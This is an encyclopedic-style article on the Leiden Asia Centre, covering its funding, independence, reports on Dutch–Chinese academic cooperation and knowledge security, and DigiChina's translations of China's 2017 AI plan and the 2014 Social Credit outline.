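# The Leiden Asia Centre and European research on Chinese digital and AI governance

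## The Leiden Asia Centre: origins, funding and role

The Leiden Asia Centre is a not-for-profit research foundation in the Dutch city of Leiden. It works closely with Leiden University but is a separate legal body. It studies contemporary Asia, above all China, Japan and Korea, and writes for officials, company managers, university administrators and journalists who have to make decisions about the region. Its subjects have ranged from North Korean forced labour to ageing in Japan. It also studies Chinese digital and AI governance, meaning the laws, plans and regulators through which China's rulers steer the internet, data and artificial intelligence. This work includes 2025 reports on China's strategy for global AI governance and on data security in Chinese cars and drones, and it overlaps with a series of reports on academic cooperation with China.

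Much of the Dutch demand for this work comes from a policy with two aims that can conflict. *Kamerbrief over strategie China* (Rijksoverheid, 2019), the letter that accompanied the Dutch cabinet's China strategy, sets out both. The cabinet wanted to cooperate with China on subjects such as climate, epidemics and care for the elderly, but it also wanted protection against cyber-espionage and political influence. Deciding which aim should prevail in a given case requires people who can read Chinese law and policy.

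### From university centre to foundation

The Leiden Asia Centre grew out of the Modern East Asia Research Centre (MEARC). In 2014 MEARC received a grant from the Vaes-Elias Fund through the Leiden University Fund, which administers the money. The Leiden Asia Centre describes the gift as a "million-dollar legacy" and attributes it to a belief that the Dutch population needed to know more about Asia and engage with it more. Its *Annual report 2017* puts the sum at several million euros. MEARC's board and three directors used the money to relaunch the centre under a new name and a new form of governance.

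The new centre opened on 27 January 2016. Frank Pieke, professor of modern China studies, became executive director, with Remco Breuker (Korean studies) and Katarzyna Cwiertka (modern Japan studies) as co-directors. It was set up to do short research projects on concrete questions, such as how Chinese investment affects the Dutch economy or whether a company can do business with North Korea. Part of Pieke's argument for this, in Leiden University's *Leiden strengthens expertise on Asia*, was that outside partners would improve the scholarship by posing questions that scholars might never think of.

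The three directors served until 2018, when the centre moved to a single leader on the advice of its supervisory board. Florian Schneider, a Leiden scholar of Chinese politics and digital media, took over that November. The executive board now has two members, Schneider and Floris Harm, a former China correspondent. The nonproliferation.eu directory entry *Leiden Asia Centre* lists Schneider as academic director and Harm as managing director. The centre has begun to cover India and Southeast Asia, and it made "Technological Transformations" one of its three themes for 2024–2026. To mark its tenth anniversary, it scheduled a symposium, "A Decade of Dialogue", in The Hague for 1 October 2026.

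### Who pays and who supervises

In its early years the centre relied on the legacy. The Vaes-Elias Fund was the only source of income in its accounts for 2016, when it received 589,797 euros, and 2017, when it received 442,900. Spending fell by about a third over the same period, from 572,033 to 386,755 euros. The accounts probably understate outside funding for the centre's projects. The Education Ministry and a government-backed programme for the creative industry fully funded one study from those years, on opportunities for Dutch designers in the redevelopment of Shenzhen, but the accounts list neither as a source of income.

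The legacy was large but finite. In its 2017 annual report, the centre judged that the size of the fund gave it a horizon "beyond the mid-twenties", a date that has now arrived. The centre still says the fund pays for its work "to a large extent", and that it also receives subsidies, grants and donations in exchange for its activities. The fund's share has presumably fallen, but the centre does not specify by how much.

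A supervisory board meets twice a year and approves a multi-year budget every two years. According to the Leiden Asia Centre's *Governance & Management*, the board has six members. Ed Kronenburg, a former Dutch ambassador to China, is the chair. Two members hold their seats by virtue of their office: the dean of Leiden University's Faculty of Humanities, now Henk te Velde, and the chair of the Leiden University Fund, now Aletta Stas-Bax. The other three sit in a personal capacity: Alexander Doorman, a partner at the law firm Freshfields; Jan Anne Schelling, head of human resources at Schoeller Allibert; and Sabine Gimbrère, who directs the City of Amsterdam's international office.

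The centre begins a study only once it has found interest outside academia, and it releases funds only when partners commit to the theme. It adopted this rule for all projects starting after 2015. Ministries, companies and other partners help frame the questions, and in 2017 some partners also sat on "sounding boards" that monitored the projects. The centre hired most researchers from outside Leiden, for three to twelve months or as freelancers.

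### The China Knowledge Network

The centre's most important tie to the Dutch state is the China Knowledge Network (CKN), which supplies research on China to all Dutch ministries. The Foreign Ministry funds the network and manages it with the Leiden Asia Centre and the Clingendael Institute, a think tank in The Hague. All the ministries jointly decide on the programme of work. According to the Leiden Asia Centre's *China Knowledge Network*, more than two hundred China specialists in the Netherlands take part. Clingendael and the centre share the secretariat, which mainly matches officials who have questions with researchers who may be able to answer them.

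The centre had been writing about how well Europeans understood China, and in November 2018 it published a study of European cooperation with China in higher education and research. The Leiden Asia Centre's *Update onderwijs en onderzoekssamenwerking tussen Nederland en China* later summarised the study as finding that European institutions benefited from the cooperation but often had insufficient awareness. Six months after the study appeared, the cabinet promised to invest in knowledge about China. This sequence does not establish that the centre's research brought the network into being.

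The official record supports a different explanation for the Dutch China knowledge network than the order of events suggests. The cabinet announced the network in its China strategy of May 2019. The foreign minister discussed it again that September in a letter to the lower house of parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019). The letter responded to a report by the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which advises the government on foreign policy and had recommended a China knowledge network inside the European Commission. The minister agreed that Europe needed more expertise, and said the Netherlands was already setting up its own network and would appoint someone to build it. In that passage, the minister gave the need for more knowledge of China as the reason and did not mention any study by the Leiden Asia Centre.

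The Foreign Ministry then began procurement by asking, in a notice of 10 September 2020, whether more than one party had the knowledge and experience to run a joint secretariat for two networks, one on China and one on Russia and Eastern Europe (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Marktconsultatie*, 2020). It offered three years of funding, with an evaluation in 2022. On 26 May 2021 a deputy director at the ministry and Clingendael's general director, Monika Sie Dhian Ho, signed the agreement to establish both networks (Clingendael, *Research experts*). Sie Dhian Ho had sat on the Leiden centre's international advisory board in 2017.

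Before the signing, DutchNews.nl's *Vigilance needed to head off Chinese government influences* (31 March 2021) had already named the network as the funder of a report on Beijing's influence among Chinese people in the Netherlands.

*The Netherlands launches Knowledge Networks China and Russia/Eastern Europe*, published by the Leiden Asia Centre, describes the centre as a co-developer of the network. In it, Lily Sprangers, the centre's manager at the time, argued that the country had plenty of opinions about China but too little depth. The centre's formal position has since grown stronger. Clingendael alone signed with the ministry in 2021, but the centre was a party to the later extension, according to China Kennisnetwerk's *Verlenging China- en Rusland Kennisnetwerken*. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer during the 2024–25 session, the cabinet promised to keep investing in China expertise.

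Ministries want advice on knowledge security, among other subjects. In Dutch policy, the term means preventing the unwanted transfer of sensitive knowledge, covert foreign influence on research and education, and the unethical use of research results. The cabinet presented a package of knowledge security measures in November 2020. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer in the 2021–22 session, it discussed the risks of unwanted transfer and covert influence alongside the benefits of international cooperation, which it still considered essential to the country's position in science.

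### How independent is it?

The centre calls itself independent. Pieke and de Graaff (2022) used the same word at the start of a report that the government had commissioned through the China Knowledge Network. The centre's relationships with the university and with the organisations that commission its research are relevant to this claim.

The centre has close ties to the university. Its office is there, Schneider holds a Leiden chair, and in 2017 a university institute handled the centre's finances, administration and personnel. The Leiden University Fund administers the legacy, and the fund's chair helps to supervise the foundation that spends it. Leiden University's *Impact and innovation* presents the centre's reports among the university's own activities on China, so outsiders can easily confuse the two. But the holders of the two reserved seats on the supervisory board cannot outvote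 the other members. They made up half of a board of four in January 2018 and are now two of six. The university sets its own policy on working with China and is not bound by the centre's reports.

An endowment should make a research body less dependent on its clients, since it can turn down a commission and still cover its costs. The centre's project rule weakens that protection. If even the legacy money is released only after partners commit, outside parties influence the agenda whether or not they pay. Some partners have also had a direct interest in the findings. When the centre planned its study of China's impact on European research and academic freedom, its partners included the Education Ministry, the national research funder NWO and the association of Dutch universities, all of which had a stake in how the study would judge Dutch practice.

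Commissioned research ties the centre even more closely to the Dutch state. The ministries of Justice and Security, Foreign Affairs, and Defence commissioned the centre's study of Chinese state influence and interference among Chinese people in the Netherlands, which Pieke led (Pieke, 2023). The centre also helps run the China Knowledge Network, which the Foreign Ministry funds, and carries out research for it.

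However, the centre remains responsible for its research and publishes its reports openly, so other specialists can check them. Funding from the network also does not seem to make the centre's findings alarmist. The 2021 report on Chinese influence found that this influence had so far been limited, but warned that Beijing had laid the groundwork for more and urged greater vigilance. This is only one case, and a ministry could easily have accepted either part of the finding. A report that embarrassed the ministry that commissioned it would be a better test of the centre's independence. Clients seem to have real influence over which questions the centre studies. It is much harder to tell from outside whether they affect the answers, so readers of a commissioned report should at least check who commissioned it.

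### Rogier Creemers and the digital work

Rogier Creemers is involved in most of the centre's work on Chinese digital policy. He is an assistant professor of modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, with a doctorate in law and training in sinology and international relations. According to the Leiden Asia Centre's *Rogier Creemers*, he directed a project for the centre on China and global cybersecurity from 2019 to 2023, funded by the Foreign Ministry. Outside the centre, he leads an NWO-funded project on big data, AI and law in China, and he co-founded DigiChina, a joint initiative with Stanford University and the American think tank New America that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy.

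In practice, it is not always clear who is affiliated with the centre. Creemers is not on its current staff list, yet the Leiden Asia Centre promotes *The Emergence of China's Smart State*, a book he edited with Straton Papagianneas and Adam Knight, as the work of "LAC's Rogier Creemers". He has also spoken at its public events, including two in June 2021, one of them on Chinese investment in European technology, according to the centre's *Activiteitenoverzicht 2021* (2024). The safest way to attribute work to the centre is to check who issued each publication.

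In January 2017, before the 2019 project, the centre began work on China's role in regulating cyberspace, with the foreign and defence ministries and Clingendael among the partners. The plan was for a free database of translated Chinese regulations and policy texts, with regular essays to explain them. Paying clients would get a digest of Chinese media and reports on particular topics. The free part of the plan resembles DigiChina, although the centre did not connect the two in its annual report.

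### A small centre in a European field

Creemers also links the centre to research elsewhere in Europe. With Sanne van der Lugt, Frans-Paul van der Putten and John Lee, he contributed to *Reverse Dependency: Making Europe's Digital Technological Strengths Indispensable to China*. The report is the work of Digital Power China, a European research consortium, though the Leiden centre lists it among its publications. It uses 12 case studies to examine where China relies on technology from the European Union and the United Kingdom, whereas European debate usually starts from Europe's reliance on Chinese goods. Its subtitle reflects the idea that Europe should cultivate those strengths so that China cannot easily do without them.

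The best-known institute of this kind in Europe is probably the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. Sebastian Heilmann, its director at the time, lectured on the value of think tanks at the Leiden centre's opening in 2016. The Leiden centre is much smaller than MERICS and covers Asia rather than only China. Of the seven staff members it lists below its board, two work on China and neither specialises in digital law. For that subject, the centre relies on Schneider and on outside experts such as Creemers and Lee.

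## University cooperation with China and Dutch knowledge security

Between 2018 and 2022 the Leiden Asia Centre published four reports on academic cooperation with China. Ingrid d'Hooghe, a China specialist who also worked at Clingendael, co-wrote all of them. The series followed a 2017 study, which the centre's *Strengthening Europe-China Collaboration in Higher Education and Research* lists alongside the others. That study looked at how well Dutch higher education suited Chinese students and whether universities should adapt it to them. In 2018, by contrast, the centre advised European governments on when they might keep some foreign researchers out.

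### The 2018 report and the checklist

Leiden Asia Centre's project plan, *Europe and China*, scheduled the research for January to June 2018. The team included Annemarie Montulet of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and David Pho of the University of Twente, so Dutch research staff helped to study their own sector. The centre and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, held more than 40 interviews with scientists and university staff who had worked with China. They also extended the research to Poland, Germany and Denmark, spoke to several Chinese researchers and made inquiries with the Dutch security services.

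The 2018 report concluded that European institutions valued the benefits of cooperation but needed a more strategic approach to it. It also argued that excluding certain foreign nationals from specific courses or projects on national security grounds "should no longer be taboo", as Havergal (2018) reported in *Barring Chinese from research projects 'should not be taboo'*. Despite that headline, the report wanted governments to consider targeted measures and did not propose excluding Chinese researchers as a group. Pieke, who by then directed MERICS, told Havergal that he did not want to allege a systematic attempt to take Western military technology, but thought European universities had made it too easy for Chinese researchers to tap into their work. He called on governments to write guidelines on what universities could do with China and how they should manage the risks.

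The joint research also led to the *Checklist for Collaboration with Chinese Universities and Other Research Institutions*, which the think tank HCSS made for the Foreign and Defence ministries. It lists ten questions for anyone considering a partnership. Six are why the partner should come from China rather than another country, what the partnership is for, what form it will take, who will pay, who may use the findings and whether commercial interests are at stake. The other four are whether staff understand the risks, whether academic freedom will suffer, whether data management is good enough and whether participants could face political pressure. Bekkers, Oosterveld and Verhagen, who wrote the checklist, wanted institutions to get more out of cooperation and said they did not mean to discourage it.

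Their interviews revealed some cases of this. One Chinese partner claimed 51% of the intellectual property in a project with a Dutch university. Representatives of a Dutch university visiting China received an "urgent request" to change the subject of a mock trial for law students. A Chinese researcher in the Netherlands came into conflict with a censor, faced threats of losing their job if they went home, and moved to the United States.

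However, the joint study found no case of "data poaching" and no tangible evidence that commercially valuable knowledge had reached China improperly through Dutch academic partnerships. Interviews are a poor way to detect theft, since the victims may not know about it, and these interviewees knew very little about how Chinese projects used big data. Still, most of the harm they could describe involved pressure on what people said and studied. The argument for guarding technology relied more on China's stated ambitions and the intelligence services' concerns.

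In September 2019 d'Hooghe and Jonas Lammertink published an update in Dutch. It focused on the Netherlands and covered recent developments that, in their view, called for a fresh look at the subject.

### The comparisons of 2020 and 2022

By 2020 d'Hooghe and Lammertink thought they had covered the risks sufficiently and turned to solutions. *Towards Sustainable Europe-China Collaboration in Higher Education in Research* (2020) covers Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They chose these countries for their geographic spread and differing experience of China, and because they could get information about them. They read policy documents in four languages, interviewed 32 European scholars and policy officers, and then discussed their recommendations with 33 people from Dutch higher education and government. This gave them a good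 view of what administrators needed, but a weaker one of how Chinese researchers experienced the growing caution.

The paper found that European responses varied widely. Some institutions had written policies, many lacked the staff or knowledge to write them, and others ignored or rejected the risks. The paper rated the British and Australian guidelines highest because they offered worked cases and practical tools. But even some good guidelines called for measures proportionate to the risk without giving universities much help in working out what was proportionate.

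To fill this gap, d'Hooghe and Lammertink recommended a framework for weighing a project's benefits against its risks, with detailed guidance for each field of research. Most of it would apply to any country, with a separate part for issues specific to China. They wanted universities to identify safe areas for cooperation, which they called "green listing", as well as dangerous ones. They also suggested that the government and the universities consider a joint national coordinating body.

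Reports of breaches were increasing, but the authors could not determine whether Chinese partners were behaving worse, Europeans were looking harder, or both. A university that relies on the number of incidents in the news could therefore overestimate how fast the danger is growing.

In 2022 the same authors compared nine national approaches to knowledge security. AWTI, the council that advises the Dutch government on science, technology and innovation, commissioned the study to learn how governments and research institutions protect the development of knowledge as geopolitical risks grow, and why their approaches differ between countries. The comparison served as input for AWTI's advice, *Knowledge in conflict*. This is the clearest link between the series and official advice, although the commission alone does not show which findings the council adopted.

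### What the university and the state did

Leiden University decided in 2019 to close its Confucius Institute, one of many Chinese-funded language and culture centres at universities worldwide. Bekkers and colleagues had identified two problems with these institutes: the Chinese education ministry recruits their staff, and the staff have less academic freedom than their Western colleagues. But Leiden hardly needed the Leiden Asia Centre's research to alert it to the issue, since the University of Chicago and Pennsylvania State University had closed their institutes in 2014, and Utrecht University's board had turned down a proposal to open one.

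In 2022 the Netherlands introduced national guidelines on knowledge security and a contact point for institutions with questions. Both resemble the centre's advice, since Pieke had called for guidelines in 2018 and d'Hooghe and Lammertink's 2020 report had suggested a national coordinating body. This is weak evidence of influence, because Britain and Australia already had guidelines, which d'Hooghe and Lammertink used as models. The cabinet's package of measures also came out in November 2020, only a month after their report, although Dutch officials had taken part in discussions of the report's recommendations.

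The government has made much less progress on the most intrusive measure, a law to screen researchers and master's students in sensitive fields. Earlier cabinets worked on the law, but education minister Rianne Letschert said in 2026 that broad screening was "not feasible", according to Advalvas' *Samenwerking met Chinese universiteiten opnieuw onder vuur* (2026). She is considering a limited version that might leave out students. Until there is a law, universities have to do the checking themselves.

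Institutions may not be able to screen applicants well. In a report for the education ministry, the research institute RAND Europe warned that applicants can easily leave military projects or certain universities off their CVs, and that some forge diplomas. Institutions will struggle to detect this, especially if a foreign government helps. RAND Europe recommended that universities and government share more information, check people more than once and work with the rest of Europe. The Dutch state has still not settled who should decide on exclusion, eight years after the Leiden Asia Centre argued that it should be open for discussion.

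### How much caution is too much?

In 1990, long before the centre existed, the predecessor of the Dutch general intelligence service (AIVD) warned that Dutch scientists were contributing to China's defence industry, the investigative outlet Follow the Money recently reported. In 2026 the AIVD again warned about espionage, including China's practice of sending students and scientists to the Netherlands to acquire knowledge and technology.

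Follow the Money focused on the "Seven Sons of National Defence", leading Chinese universities that work closely with the military. More than half of their budget goes to research with military uses, such as missiles and satellites. Eindhoven University of Technology and Maastricht University recently cut ties with all seven. Other Dutch universities acknowledge the risks and promise to be careful, but do not want a ban for now.

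A committee at Radboud University in Nijmegen has proposed much broader measures, advising the university to suspend institutional cooperation with thirteen Chinese partners and turn away students on China Scholarship Council (CSC) grants, which the Chinese government funds. The board expects to decide in 2027, according to Vox magazine's *Universiteit Leiden ziet na kritiek af van samenwerking met Chinese universiteit* (2026).

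Lambeets (2026), in *Adviesrapport over China gaat veel te ver, vinden deze wetenschappers*, asked Radboud scientists what they would lose. Floris de Lange, a neuroscientist, has supervised seven CSC students in fifteen years and never noticed any pressure on them. His lab would carry on without them but be less productive. The scholarship contracts require someone to stand guarantor in case the student does not return to China. De Lange replied that contracts for PhD students from Turkey, Brazil and Indonesia contain similar clauses. He also compared the progress reports that the Chinese embassy requests to those he writes each year for his European grant.

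Seven good experiences are weak evidence, particularly since a student under pressure would have reason to hide it. The comparison with European grants is also imperfect, because an embassy represents the state to which the student is expected to return. De Lange's objection to a single rule for the whole university is stronger. He accepts that research on human rights in Tibet may carry risks that his own work on how the brain processes sights and sounds does not. D'Hooghe and Lammertink made a similar point when they asked for guidance tailored to each field.

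Roshan Cools, who directs a neuroimaging centre at Radboud, argued that cutting ties with China would leave Nijmegen behind because the country is quickly catching up in conceptual innovation. Cools also thinks cooperation has political value. In Cools's experience, Chinese PhD students often arrive timid and too obedient, and learn to think critically in Nijmegen.

D'Hooghe and Lammertink noted in 2020 that many scholars and policymakers worried that too much emphasis on risk could lead to discrimination against Chinese researchers. A ban based on who pays for a scholarship would treat everyone with that scholarship alike, whatever their subject or conduct. More recent advice linked to the centre reflects some of this concern. In *Changing Perspectives Towards Conditions for Sustainable EU-China Academic Collaboration* (2026), the secretariat of China Kennisnetwerk summarised a report that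 recommended investing in partnerships and improving conditions for Chinese students and researchers in the Netherlands.

### Leiden's plan with Xi'an Jiaotong University

The dispute reached Leiden in November 2026. The university had worked with Xi'an Jiaotong University, a leading Chinese research university, for ten years. In March, Leiden University (2026) celebrated the anniversary and reported that eighteen doctoral candidates had entered a joint PhD track. Jasper Knoester, the dean of science, looked forward to "a prolonged partnership in research and education".

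Knoester's next plan was much bigger. Leiden's university weekly, Mare, described it in *Samenwerking met China plotseling afgeblazen*. The two universities would offer Chinese students three joint degrees, in mathematics, computer science, and data science and artificial intelligence. Each year 50 students would join the third year of mathematics, 50 computer science and 100 data science. Each would pay a fee of 19,200 euros, so Leiden would receive 3.84 million euros a year before costs if all 200 paid in full. According to Sleutelstad's *Universiteit Leiden ziet af van onderwijssamenwerking op Hainan* (2026), the students would spend the rest of their degree on the Chinese island of Hainan and graduate with full diplomas from both universities.

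The 2019 checklist is one way to examine this plan, used here only as an illustration and based on press accounts. None of the reports in *Mare*, *Sleutelstad*, *Vox* or *Advalvas* mentions the Leiden Asia Centre, so they give no indication that the university consulted it or used the checklist.

**Why China, and for what purpose?** Leiden could cite a decade of joint research and its partner's academic standing as reasons for the plan, but many staff thought it was mainly about money. The press accounts contain no detailed academic case for bringing in 200 students a year. Bekkers and colleagues advise institutions to write down their goals and consider whether they can achieve them.

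The main objection among staff concerned the form the plan would take. Fifty more students would nearly double the third year of mathematics, a small programme taught in Dutch. The Chinese degree begins with a year of general education, so the newcomers would probably know less mathematics than their Leiden classmates. The faculty board promised that the newcomers would reach the same level, but did not work out how to teach large groups of students who spoke no Dutch.

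Bekkers and colleagues warn that financial dependence on Chinese sources makes an institution more vulnerable. The fees would have come from students, which looks safer than direct funding from a Chinese institution, but once Leiden had hired lecturers for 200 extra students, it would have found the programme hard to end.

**Who could use the knowledge and data, and for what?** Mathematicians feared that knowledge of new cryptography would end up in China, and staff worried that students would gain access to sensitive European datasets. The data risk seems more serious, since third-year courses mostly teach published mathematics, while a student's research project can involve material that is not public. The Australian think tank ASPI has linked Xi'an Jiaotong to Chinese defence companies, which is also relevant to the checklist's question about commercial interests. But Xi'an Jiaotong is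 not one of the "Seven Sons", so the rule adopted in Eindhoven and Maastricht would not have stopped the plan. A screening law that exempted students would not have covered it either.

Many staff clearly understood the risks, but the faculty involved them late. The faculty council first discussed the plan behind closed doors, then considered it at a public meeting in the middle of summer. The documents had not been sent out beforehand, and there was no quorum. At Knoester's urging, enough members gave their approval outside the meeting. In September the plan received permission to go to the Chinese government, though the final decision on the partnership was still to come.

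**Would academic freedom suffer, and could people face political pressure?** Staff raised concerns about the lack of academic freedom and human rights in China, where the students would do most of their degree. The checklist also warns that fellow students may monitor one another, a risk that seems greater in a cohort of 200 than for a single PhD student. Leiden students worried that a degree linked to China might count against them with employers that have strict security requirements. Some student assistants in mathematics planned to strike.

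The checklist does not weight these answers or specify how many bad ones should stop a project. D'Hooghe and Lammertink were right to ask for a framework that does both. Even so, the questions about purpose, teaching and data would have exposed serious gaps well before September.

On 20 November, three days after the newspaper *NRC* reported on the unrest, the university announced that the two sides had dropped the plan by mutual agreement. It gave no reasons. Caroline van Overbeeke, a university spokesperson, later told *Mare* that the decision followed a broader assessment of substantive, strategic and administrative considerations, including the concerns of staff and students. She said the *NRC* coverage had not been decisive, though the timing suggests that it at least sped up the decision.

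As a dean in Groningen, Knoester had been involved in a similar case, the university's plan for a campus in the Chinese city of Yantai. Groningen dropped the plan after council members resisted it, reportedly over academic freedom, according to the South China Morning Post's *Top Dutch university cancels plan for China campus 'over academic freedom concerns'*.

Leiden and Xi'an Jiaotong have left open the possibility of a joint teaching programme later. Leiden may have better rules for judging one by then. Leiden University (2026) announced in April that its board would develop a uniform assessment framework for international collaborations. The notice focused particularly on Gaza and the West Bank. Leiden's Faculty of Governance and Global Affairs is exploring exchanges, study trips and summer schools with Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Dean Koen Caminada stressed that this was no "mega-programme"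 and that the talks, which may continue in China in January, were at an early stage. A council member asked how the faculty would avoid another late cancellation. Caminada replied that the Xi'an Jiaotong plan was probably off but that this was not yet certain, which contradicted the university's own announcement.

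## DigiChina, China's 2017 AI plan and the Social Credit System

Universities considering Chinese partners and ministries considering Chinese laws need to know what officials in Beijing have written, but few of their staff can read it. Creemers began addressing this problem during his doctoral and postdoctoral research, when he compiled China Copyright and Media, a free online database of Chinese legal and policy texts on media, intellectual property, ideology and technology. He translated most of them himself. More than 800 academic papers have cited the database, according to DigiChina, a larger translation project that absorbed part of its contents. The database is still online, but only as an archive.

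China's 2017 AI plan and its 2014 outline for a Social Credit System, two of the texts Creemers helped translate, became famous abroad. Foreign readers often read stronger claims into both than the Chinese text supports.

### How DigiChina works

DigiChina, which Creemers co-founded, began as informal work among analysts at several universities, think tanks and consultancies. Graham Webster, then at Yale Law School's China centre, became its coordinator and still edits it. The group then approached New America, which agreed to host the project, Webster recalled in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. Its first work appeared in July 2017. According to DigiChina, by the following year 12 scholars from 10 organisations had contributed and a Harvard and MIT fund for AI ethics had promised $250,000.

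On 6 June 2019 New America (2019) announced that Stanford University would become a joint host of DigiChina. Ian Wallace, who directed New America's cybersecurity programme, said DigiChina needed a university partner to achieve its potential. From March 2021 new material appeared only on Stanford's site, and the older work followed that October, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). The Leiden Asia Centre was a partner in 2019, and its staff and students contributed research. DigiChina now lists Stanford as its host and the Ford Foundation as its main funder, and does not mention the Leiden centre. DigiChina's translations are therefore not the centre's publications, even where Creemers signed them with a Leiden affiliation.

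The published credits suggest that several people who know both the language and the subject work on each translation, and someone else reads it. Four translators worked on the 2017 AI plan, took comments from John Costello, a New America fellow, and gave readers an address for reporting errors. In *Translation*, Triolo and Kania translated a follow-up plan from the industry ministry, and Webster edited it. The project also records later changes, as in October 2018, when Webster changed the AI plan's English title from "Next Generation" to "New Generation" and added a note. This is careful expert editing, though the credits do not list a second translator working independently from the Chinese.

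Not all texts from China Copyright and Media went through this process. DigiChina's copy of the Social Credit outline carries a warning that nobody has edited or double-checked it since Creemers first posted it.

The project is still active in 2026, but it translates less. Webster told Hendrix in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (2025) that translation had become "a little less important" and that the project now published periodic in-depth reports. Better machine translation may be one reason, although Webster did not mention it. Recent work includes a guide to Chinese terms for AI agents, DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), and a December 2025 study of China's open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The project also gathered short expert commentaries on the new five-year plan in March 2026 and on the World AI Conference that July.

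### The AI plan and its targets

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the New Generation AI Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), the first complete English version, followed on 1 August. The other two translators were Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group and Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology. The translation reached readers well beyond academia, and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reissued it in its series *In Their Own Words*.

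The plan has three stages, each with targets for the technology, the industry and the rules around it.

| By | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
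| 2030 | World-leading; "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

The core industry would have to grow almost sevenfold in ten years. The larger figures are a less strict test because they depend on which industries officials count as related.

The plan's legal goals are more specific than the table suggests. The State Council wanted research into who is liable, in civil and criminal law, when an AI system causes harm. It also wanted a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and traceable AI systems so that someone could be held to account. It gave priority to safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots because those technologies were closest to use. Supervisors would oversee algorithms from design to application, with heavier penalties for abusing data or violating privacy. The plan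 describes jobs as a near-term concern and social ethics as a long-term one.

The vocabulary of these passages can mislead readers used to Western debates about AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it can cover a faulty robot, a data leak and a threat to the state. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 conference that "controllable", another stock word in the plan, may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought it significant that Xi Jinping had now spoken publicly of AI and "loss of control", a more alarming phrase, but was unsure whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it.

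### "The" primary centre or "a" major one?

The best-known phrase in the plan is its goal for 2030, *shijie zhuyao rengong zhineng chuangxin zhongxin* (世界主要人工智能创新中心), literally "world main artificial intelligence innovation centre". Creemers and his co-translators translated it as "the world's primary AI innovation center".

Chinese has no articles and does not usually mark plurals, so the translators had to supply "the". *Zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major". "A major world centre for AI innovation" and "one of the world's main centres" are therefore also correct translations.

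The choice between "*the* primary centre" and "*a* major centre" changes what would count as success. Under the first wording, the plan fails if the United States still leads in 2030. Under the second, both countries can qualify, and China has arguably met the goal already. In DigiChina's July 2026 forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group described Chinese models as approaching the frontier.

Other versions were stronger. Kania's analysis, published with the translation, used "premier innovation center", which suggests quality as well as size. An interviewer for Digital Asia Hub (2017) quoted the translation accurately, then asked Creemers about a plan to become "the global AI innovation hub and leader", which made leadership a separate claim.

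DigiChina's version also omits a smaller word, *zongti* ("overall"), which comes before the phrase about reaching a world-leading level in the Chinese sentence. China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), a short English summary on a legal website, keeps the word in its statement that Chinese AI will "generally be world-leading". A country can lead overall and still trail in some fields, such as advanced chips, where the plan identifies a gap.

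"Primary" has some support, since the same passage calls for world-leading technology and the drafters wanted China to occupy the "commanding heights" of the field. But they also hoped that China would become "a leading innovation-style nation", which implies that there are others, so "a major centre" is the safer reading. The plan is very ambitious either way, but the English word "the" is weak evidence for an argument about Chinese supremacy.

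### Why the plan does not work like a law

The State Council instructed provincial governments, ministries and bodies under its direct control to implement the plan. China Justice Observer classifies it as government policy. The plan sets out what officials should promote and which laws they should prepare, but unlike a statute, it does not give companies and citizens duties that a court could enforce. The binding rules on data and AI came separately.

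In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Creemers explained the AI plan's form by comparing Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid. The leadership first identifies the main tension of the period, which at that time was between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity. Smaller problems flow down from it, and each needs its own solution. The resulting plan was "not a moonshot", which would have one clear objective. It resembled a wish list for Santa, with some phrases included only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. Creemers told Digital Asia Hub that it was like a Christmas tree, with something for every department.

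However, he did not think the plan was empty, because officials had spent political capital on it and would put considerable resources behind it. That December, the industry ministry published an action plan for 2018–2020 that turned part of the strategy into nearer-term work. But in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the state set targets. This will make it hard to tell how much the plan contributed if China reaches the 2030 goal. Triolo and Webster wrote in 2017 that private momentum might matter more than any government plan.

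In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the five-year plan for 2026–2030, Triolo called such documents "high-level guidance". Ben Murphy, who manages translation at a Georgetown University research centre, found that the new plan had many aspirations but few specifics.

The four translators agreed on the English text but disagreed about what mattered in the plan. Creemers thought it was a mistake to see the plan as a bid for world domination, since military modernisation was one goal among several and the plan also concerned healthcare for an ageing population, city transport and the accountability of civil servants. Kania stressed international competition and the transfer of technology between civilian and military users, and thought China might overtake the United States. The text supports both interpretations, as it has sections on intelligent elder care and military-civilian integration.

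### The Social Credit outline of 2014

The State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014) addresses moral conduct more broadly than the AI plan does. It covers government, commerce, society and the courts. By 2020 China was to have basic laws and standards for social credit, a credit system covering all of society, and working mechanisms to reward people who keep trust and punish those who break it. The outline cites food and drug scandals, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic misconduct as problems.

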